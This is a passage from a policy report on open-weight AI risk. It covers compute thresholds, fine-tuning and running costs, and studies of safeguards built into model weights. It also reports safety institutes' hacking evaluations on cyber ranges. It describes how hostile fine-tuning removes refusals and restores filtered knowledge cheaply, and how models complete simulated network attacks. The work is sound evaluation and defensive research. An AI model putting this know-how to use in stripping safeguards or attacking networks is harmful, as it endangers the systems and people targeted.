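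That seems right but incomplete, because a first filter still has to catch the models that matter. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it drops tenfold in about fifteen months. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop takes just over two years. Either way, a legislature would have little time to update a compute threshold, though a voluntary body could do it at its next meeting.

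Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. He added that the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

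David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a 10²⁵ threshold days before Anthropic's disclosure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that it could burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories, and that it was about a hundred times below the level of leading models. The disclosure weakens the second point, since many leading models turned out to be much closer to 10²⁵ than he assumed. The first point is harder to dismiss, because a 10²⁵ run costs about $14 million at the example's prices, which a start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not.

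A low threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such counts may be too high. Still, Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the growing number of large models is a reason to raise the threshold, so as not to overwhelm the people doing the checking, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so as not to miss capable models.

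A threshold also captures little of what happens after pre-training, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, but later stages matter a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Claude Sonnet models that predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score.

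Users can also raise performance by giving a finished model more computing power for each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below a threshold perform as well as models above it. But someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computing power might not be able to make good use of most of it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports regulating through compute but acknowledges that progress in hardware and software will erode many such mechanisms over time. For a voluntary safety body, compute thresholds are probably still useful for deciding which of its members' models to test first. They are much less useful for finding dangerous open-weight models, since producing one may not require a large training run.

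### Training over the internet

Individuals might also pool their computers, but communication between them is the usual obstacle. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast cables between machines in the same building. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that lets each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing an update. In their experiments, this cut communication about 500-fold without making the model worse.

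In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. By the 6*ND* rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost around $80,000 at the example's prices. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is more than 1,600 times larger.

The contributors used servers with data-centre chips, not home computers. Spreading a training run across the world doesn't reduce the number of operations, and usually adds some overhead. But it could change who can notice the run. A company that rents out 30,000 chips to one customer can guess what they are for, while a few hundred chips at each of a hundred sites look like ordinary business.

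So far, decentralised training suits a well-organised group better than a person working alone. It is mostly a concern for efforts to track large training runs. For someone who only wants a capable model, downloading one is far easier.

### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, as in the earlier example, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the prices above, that is about three GPU-hours, or $6. The real bill would be higher because the weights and the working numbers for training them don't fit on one chip, the first attempt may fail, and somebody has to prepare the data. But most people can still afford a cost in the tens or hundreds of dollars.

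A common technique called low-rank adaptation further reduces the hardware needed to adapt a model. It leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the model's behaviour. This takes much less memory than retraining all the weights, so a person can adapt a small model on a single gaming graphics card. The extra numbers fit in a small file, which is easy to share with anyone who has the same base model.

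More ambitious changes cost much more. Heim and Koessler estimated that developers usually fine-tune a model with around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and the largest share they knew of was about 14%. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% would cost about $1.4 million and 14% about $19 million. DeepSeek reported spending only $294,000 on the additional training that turned an existing base model into R1.

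The cost of fine-tuning therefore depends on what the user wants to change. Changing a model's manner, or training it to stop refusing requests, generally needs little data and so little money. Teaching it a difficult skill that it lacks can require a budget and staff. The claim that "anyone can fine-tune" an open-weight model is true of the first kind of change, but misleading if it is taken to include difficult new skills.

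Anyone who wants to fine-tune one of the largest open models needs machines with enough memory to hold it. Some hosts offer fine-tuning as a service, which removes this need but lets the host see the training data.

### Running a model at home

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the performance of the best models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. According to a copy of the underlying analysis on the Longterm Wiki, anyone with one Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best performance of six to twelve months earlier. The comparison used four measures, including science questions and a ranking based on users' preferences.

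These models had up to about 40 billion weights. Users can store each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, 40 billion weights take up 20 gigabytes, which fits in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory.

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Another reason to expect a longer lag is that small models have less room for facts, and answering test questions is weak evidence that a model can keep working on a long task. A model with excellent scores may keep making mistakes when someone uses it to plan a complicated attack.

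In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. That estimate covers open models of any size, so models that fit on a gaming card must be at least as far behind, and are probably further behind. Small models have still kept improving. In November 2026, Willison wrote about using Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop.

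Meanwhile, the best open models have become too large for home computers. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits each, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than 43 RTX 5090 graphics cards can hold. A user can keep part of a model on slower storage, but it may then answer so slowly that it is hardly usable.

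Renting is much more practical than buying. Kimi K3 fits on three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each, which would cost $48 an hour at $2 per chip. An afternoon's rental is affordable, but a year of continuous use would cost about $420,000. Most users instead send their questions to a hosting service, which spreads the cost of the machines over many customers and charges by the token.

*The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Better hardware, better algorithms, and competition and other economic forces caused the fall. However, much of the progress on the hardest benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so the newest performance remains expensive.

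The computing power needed also depends on how many copies of a model a person wants to run. One copy on a gaming graphics card can help somebody write a convincing scam email. Running thousands of copies to look for weaknesses in thousands of companies at once requires a data centre or a large payment to a hosting company. Some misuse, such as getting advice on making a weapon, does not require that scale.

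### Recipes, agent software and distillation

Some capabilities spread without anyone paying for a large training run. When a developer publishes its training code or a paper explaining its methods, others can get the same results with less trial and error. In the formula from Ho et al., they get a higher *b* for free.

Improvements made after pre-training can yield especially large gains for their cost. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can raise capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If someone publishes an improvement equivalent to a tenfold increase, a model that cost $14 million to train could perform like one that cost $139 million. This example is a favourable case, because many improvements help only with certain tasks.

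Agent software lets a model use a web browser or run code, keep notes, check its work and try again. Much of this software is open-source, and people can attach it to almost any open-weight model. A model may therefore become more capable after its release without any change to its weights. A safety body that tested the model at release would have to test it again with newer software to know what people can do with it.

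Distillation is another shortcut. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it can keep a comparable model below a compute threshold. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation because they wanted to measure progress in training from scratch. For people who can distill an existing model, the computing power needed to catch up may fall more than sixfold a year.

A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a rate of sixtyfold a year. A commenter objects that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability, but that reasoning models have shifted some of that cost from training to use. A model may be very cheap to train and still expensive to run on hard problems. The sixtyfold rate may therefore hold for some narrow comparisons without applying to every capability.

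The spread of methods makes it harder to slow the spread of capabilities by monitoring large clusters of chips. The user backslashN describes one proposal, Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. This was supposed to be safe because every cluster big enough to use them would be monitored. If leading models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough. According to a reply in the same discussion, however, a model on the level of Claude Fable might still need about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods.

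Secrecy also slows outside safety research, and it would leave the best methods with a few companies. A voluntary body could ask its members to withhold a particular recipe that makes dangerous capabilities cheap to develop. Members would often agree, since they already have commercial reasons to keep such methods secret. But the request would not apply to a university group or a foreign company that discovered the same method independently.

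### Individual, rented and concentrated access

One person can now run and lightly fine-tune a small open-weight model with a gaming card or a few dollars of rented computing time, and no host or cloud company needs to know. Once the weights are public, a voluntary body has essentially no influence over this use. It should expect people to have roughly similar models at home, though probably less reliable ones, six to twelve months after the leading companies reach a given benchmark score.

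Users mostly rent the computing power for running the largest open models, for more extensive fine-tuning, and for training runs costing up to a few million dollars. The company that rents it out can refuse a customer or investigate suspicious use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest cloud companies and are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, so they could agree there on common checks for customers. Smaller providers could win customers from them by asking fewer questions, unless the law gave those providers similar duties.

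Training the most capable models remains concentrated among a few companies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The quarter's spending also paid for experiments and serving customers, but it would cover about seventy of the $139 million training runs in the example. A rival that can afford one such run still can't try as many ideas or recover as easily from a failure.

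Computing power is less concentrated than the spending suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow considerably within a few years. Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Enough capacity already exists outside the leading laboratories for other well-funded companies to train strong models, and any of them can publish the weights.

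## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

A voluntary body that cannot control users might still set standards for what goes into a model before release. Such standards would be worth having only if their effects survived attempts to undo them. Researchers have tested this by building protected models and then attacking them.

### Refusals and early tamper resistance

Trained refusals are weak protection once the weights are public, because safety training tends to suppress a dangerous ability rather than remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains this in a review of research on models' inner workings.

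Much of the research in 2024 was aimed at making safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning hard to undo. One prominent method, TAR, simulated attacks during training so that the model would learn to withstand them. Developers of such defences often reported that their safeguards survived thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, several of whose authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

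In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. All 21 lost their safeguards while keeping most of their general ability, and no defence held against a full-strength attack. The TAR model did slightly better than the others, but even before it was attacked it scored only 18% on a general knowledge test, against 45% for the undefended model, partly because it no longer answered in the right format. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but two larger ones did no better in preliminary tests.

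Unlearning tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead. They also report that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples.

### Deep Ignorance

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project of AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI. They trained several language models of identical design, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, but excluded most of the text about biological threats from the training data for some of them.

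The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed at this stage, which took very little computation. In the second stage, a small classifier separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology among the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cruder version without the classifier, which removed every document the blocklist caught, or 8–9% of the total.

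To test what the models didn't know, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% on these questions without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest of the four answers. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

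In the main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models stayed substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training lasted. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't weaken the filter's effect either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. This is an advantage because most people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards but may do so by accident.

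The filter failed when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models answered well because they could read the facts they could not recall. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

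This failure matters less for users who can already find the right paper, because they gain less from having a model explain it. But many models can now search the web themselves, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody seems to have tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject can research it as well as one that has it. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, so the missing knowledge may still limit the model somewhat.

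O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

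### What it costs to put the knowledge back

An attack of 10,000 steps uses 300 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of what the models saw in their original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single chip and costs $50, and that reversing the safeguard costs under $100. The second estimate goes a little beyond the evidence, since O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to 10,000 steps and not a full recovery of the capability. Still, an attacker who can afford 10,000 steps can probably afford 50,000.

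O'Brien and colleagues accept this and argue that the training text is harder to get. The question set and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the material was fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material would take expertise that most attackers lack. This is plausible for knowledge that is scattered or unpublished, but nobody has measured how good the text has to be for the attack to work.

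For some biology models, filtering the training data fails as a safeguard because the removed data is public and can be added back. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text, and developers usually publish their weights. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and left their other abilities almost unchanged. But training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 even at the largest size.

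That cost rose at least thirtyfold between the models with 150 million and 3 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. Most of the rise comes from model size, since a model twenty times larger costs about twenty times as much to train on the same data, with or without a filter. The amount of data needed for recovery rose much less, perhaps twofold to fourfold.

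Researchers had to build their own pairs of filtered and unfiltered models because Evo 2, the best-known example of this safeguard, has no unfiltered version. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) treats that exclusion as a test of filtering and compares the model before and after further training on viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues describe another experiment from 2025, in which training Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit. The exclusion was therefore at least partly reversible, but without an unfiltered Evo 2, nobody can tell how much ability it originally removed.

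Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering the training data of protein models is not a robust safeguard by itself and that it may be necessary to control access to the models or the data. Restricting a small amount of data might have a lasting effect, because a model trained without one family of viruses learned little about it from the others. If so, the organisations that hold biological databases could matter as much as those that train models.

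### Newer methods

Several teams have tried to improve on filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead, which loses less of the harmless text around them. This also made it easier to train a model that knows little about dangerous biology to decline to discuss it. Models that had lost whole documents struggled to tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones and refused ordinary requests too, while models filtered word by word learned the difference better than unfiltered models did.

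In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, at every fiftieth training step, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The aim is to steer the model away from the subject during training rather than remove the knowledge afterwards.

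The researchers measured success by how much medical text it took to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Undoing suppression took 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone in their largest model, which had about 1 billion weights, and three times as much in their smallest. General ability hardly suffered, though the model got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

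The twentyfold gain is much less impressive in absolute terms, from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million. By the 6*ND* rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 2.1 million tokens takes about half a minute on one data-centre chip. Filtering alone held for 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is odd that it failed after 100,000 here. The two studies used different models, subjects and tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specialised questions. A model probably learns the style of a subject's texts long before it learns the facts. Any standard that requires "tamper resistance" would have to specify which test it means.

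A third method keeps the knowledge but makes it removable. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model small extra modules and directed what it learned from sensitive text mainly into them. The developer could then publish the model without a module and keep the complete version for approved users, which would suit tiered release. But the more the sensitive text can also change the shared part of the model, the better the complete version becomes at the subject, and the more of that knowledge remains when the developer removes the module.

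All these models are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering may work better at larger sizes, since Rathi and Radford, like Maiwald and colleagues, found that it removed more ability from larger models. Their results on durability differ, however. As size increased, recovering the ability took a growing share of the original amount of training data in the protein models, but a shrinking share in Rathi and Radford's language models. Larger models are also generally better at using information in the prompt, and filtering is weakest when the prompt supplies what was filtered out.

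### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers assumed that the safeguards would fail and measured how dangerous the model could become without them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to produce versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

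Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

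The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and all the models failed every task in simulated computer networks unless they received hints. The method remains useful, but these results are a poor guide to the open-weight models of late 2026, which are much better at hacking.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so a better attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable. Outsiders ran some tests and gave advice, but OpenAI designed the study, interpreted it and made the decision.

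In a less noticed result, the study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training but not in o4-mini's, yet the two performed about equally well on biology tests. The comparison is loose because these are two different models, and halving a dataset is much milder than trying to remove it. Still, a developer could truthfully say it filtered its data even if the filtering had almost no effect on the model's capabilities.

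### Where filtering fits badly

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, and less well on general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggest this is because a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or obliging, but cannot guess a laboratory technique.

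Cybersecurity is a harder case because the harmful and ordinary skills are so similar. A programmer repairing a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a model that had never read about software flaws would presumably write less secure code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely connected to useful ones, and none of the filtering experiments above tried to do so.

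The gpt-oss study gives another reason for doubt, because the model failed at hacking tasks mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, using its tools clumsily or giving up on a promising approach too soon. If those are the main obstacles, making a model a better assistant could also make it better at hacking, and there would be no particular text to leave out of its training data. For cyber capabilities, a voluntary body may therefore have to rely much more on measurement and warning than on shaping the model.

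### What a reviewing body could ask for

The UK AI Security Institute rates curating the training data and giving auditors full access to a model as two of the most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, though these ratings are its researchers' best guesses. The two techniques work well together because curating the data may reduce the danger, and auditors with full access can check whether it has.

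A body that adopted a filtering standard could fairly easily make the case for it to developers, because the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used under 1% of training compute and had no measurable effect on unrelated abilities. But the standard would have to require a specific result, not just filtering. Developers often don't document how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why one filter worked and another did not.

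OpenAI's method is one way to specify that result. A reviewer who tests only the finished model can mistake superficial refusals for safety, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that developers have an incentive to exploit this. A worst-case test removes most of that incentive. It also provides the comparison with existing models needed to judge marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues add that developers should consider absolute risk too.

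A reviewing body could ask a developer what budget and skills it assumed the attacker had, which existing models it used for comparison, and whether it gave them the same treatment. It could also ask the developer to repeat the test with the missing knowledge supplied in the prompt, since a filtered model may look much safer without it. These requests cost little, but running the whole test independently is expensive, because $1 million of computing time is a third of the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for 2025 and a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget. Most bodies would have to check the developer's work instead of redoing it, or test against an attacker with a much smaller budget.

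*Open Technical Problems* identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. There was also no agreed way to run such tests, so different developers' results might not be comparable. Of the paper's 16 open problems, this is among those a voluntary body could help with most directly, by getting its members to agree on a common set of attacks and a common way to measure their cost. Others need more research first, such as how to mark a model's weights so that investigators can recognise a modified copy, or how to run a trial release in which part of the model stays on the developer's servers.

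Even a good filter protects the public only while no equally capable unfiltered model is available.

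## Safety institutes' tests of open-weight models

Safety institutes cannot order a developer to keep a model's weights private, but they can measure what an open-weight model can do and how long open models took to catch up with closed ones. They have published far more of these measurements for hacking than for any other danger, probably in part because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked.

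### Narrow tasks and simulated networks

The British institute, AISI, uses two kinds of hacking test, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Its narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website, breaking a cipher, or reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 it uses to compare models over time, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

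The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps on its own, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The narrow tasks provide more data, but the range is closer to a real attack because the model has to plan and keep going. However, the range's results are harder to interpret. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell from its progress alone whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task. According to TechInformed, the later steps also need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has probably done much less than half the work.

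### The comparison of July 2026

For its first public comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 narrow tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) used the same results to place V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would allow a lag of up to eight months.

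AISI also ran the models ten times each on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results from the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

It concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the cyber range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore have been more than seven months.

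American results from late 2025 also suggest the gap used to be wide. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking problems. GPT-5, released three months earlier, solved 73.5%.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may differ. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs, but the extra attempts only help with attacks that V4-Pro can sometimes complete.

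AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't tune its software to improve their performance. On the other hand, the range had no human defenders or security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also warns against applying the results to anything other than hacking.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published a preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, days before the weights came out.

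One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Each of the 41 tasks gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The results range from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like.

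Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The strongest models achieved arbitrary code execution, the top result on the scale, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, but Kimi K3 never achieved it.

On The Last Ones, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. One success is enough to support that conclusion, although the best closed models were much more reliable, succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts.

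In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete this range, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). An open-weight model therefore completed it only about three months after the first closed model, which is shorter than the average lags.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the simulated network. The institutes switched off the safeguards around the American models, so those models could attempt the same tasks. This is the right way to compare underlying abilities, but the public versions an attacker would use block some of these requests. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal than its lower scores suggest.

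Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than on general benchmarks. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained it partly on answers from Claude, which would have included little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If so, a closed developer's safeguards would also slow the spread of a capability to open models. This explanation is a guess, and any such protection was brief, since another open-weight model was writing much stronger exploits within weeks.

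### GLM-5.3 and the effect of test settings

That model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested it with ExploitBench, where it averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below the 2.80 of the older GLM-5.2. The institute was suspicious, so it read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks.

The institute then changed three settings for how its software turned on the model's reasoning and passed earlier reasoning back to it. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.3 reached the highest exploit level on eight tasks, including seven with arbitrary code execution, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached it on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The comparison with Opus 4.8 may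 overstate GLM-5.3's lead, because the institute had published the Claude score of 5.22 before it corrected the settings.

Other testers got similar scores for GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported about 8.70, and CAISI about 9.8, though CAISI took the best of three tries at each task. The first Japanese result would have made one of the most capable open-weight models look almost harmless. The institute noticed the problem because the score was implausibly low, and it might have missed a setting that only halved the score.

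The institute warns that a particular test may miss an ability the model has, especially since attackers can change the software around an open-weight model and try again as often as they like. The benchmark can also overstate a model's ability, because it runs V8 without the browser's other protections and uses known flaws whose solutions the model may have seen in training. Success does not show that a model can break into a real browser or discover a new flaw.

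Results also go out of date quickly. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had been public for at least a month when the report came out. The test would have been inexpensive to repeat. Its 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in model fees and took about 74 hours to run.

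### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of ten attempts

In December 2026 the British institute reported that an open-weight model had reached the level of June's best closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

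The easiest of the three, Doing Life, is a small company network with 23 attack steps. Every machine has real-time antivirus software, and weaker login methods are switched off. In Doing Life Advanced, the model has to break in from outside through a vulnerable website, and the machines run up-to-date software. Zero Energy, the hardest, has no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and a security review found no other route.

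Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in two. Kimi completed the Advanced version once, while Mythos 5 came close but never completed it. Both failed on Zero Energy. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into cooperating.

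Kimi completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is too small a difference to show that Kimi is the better hacker. If both models had the same 25% chance of success on each attempt, their numbers of successes would still differ in about four out of five such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for Kimi and from about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. With Mythos 5 on two successes, Kimi would have needed eight for the difference to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

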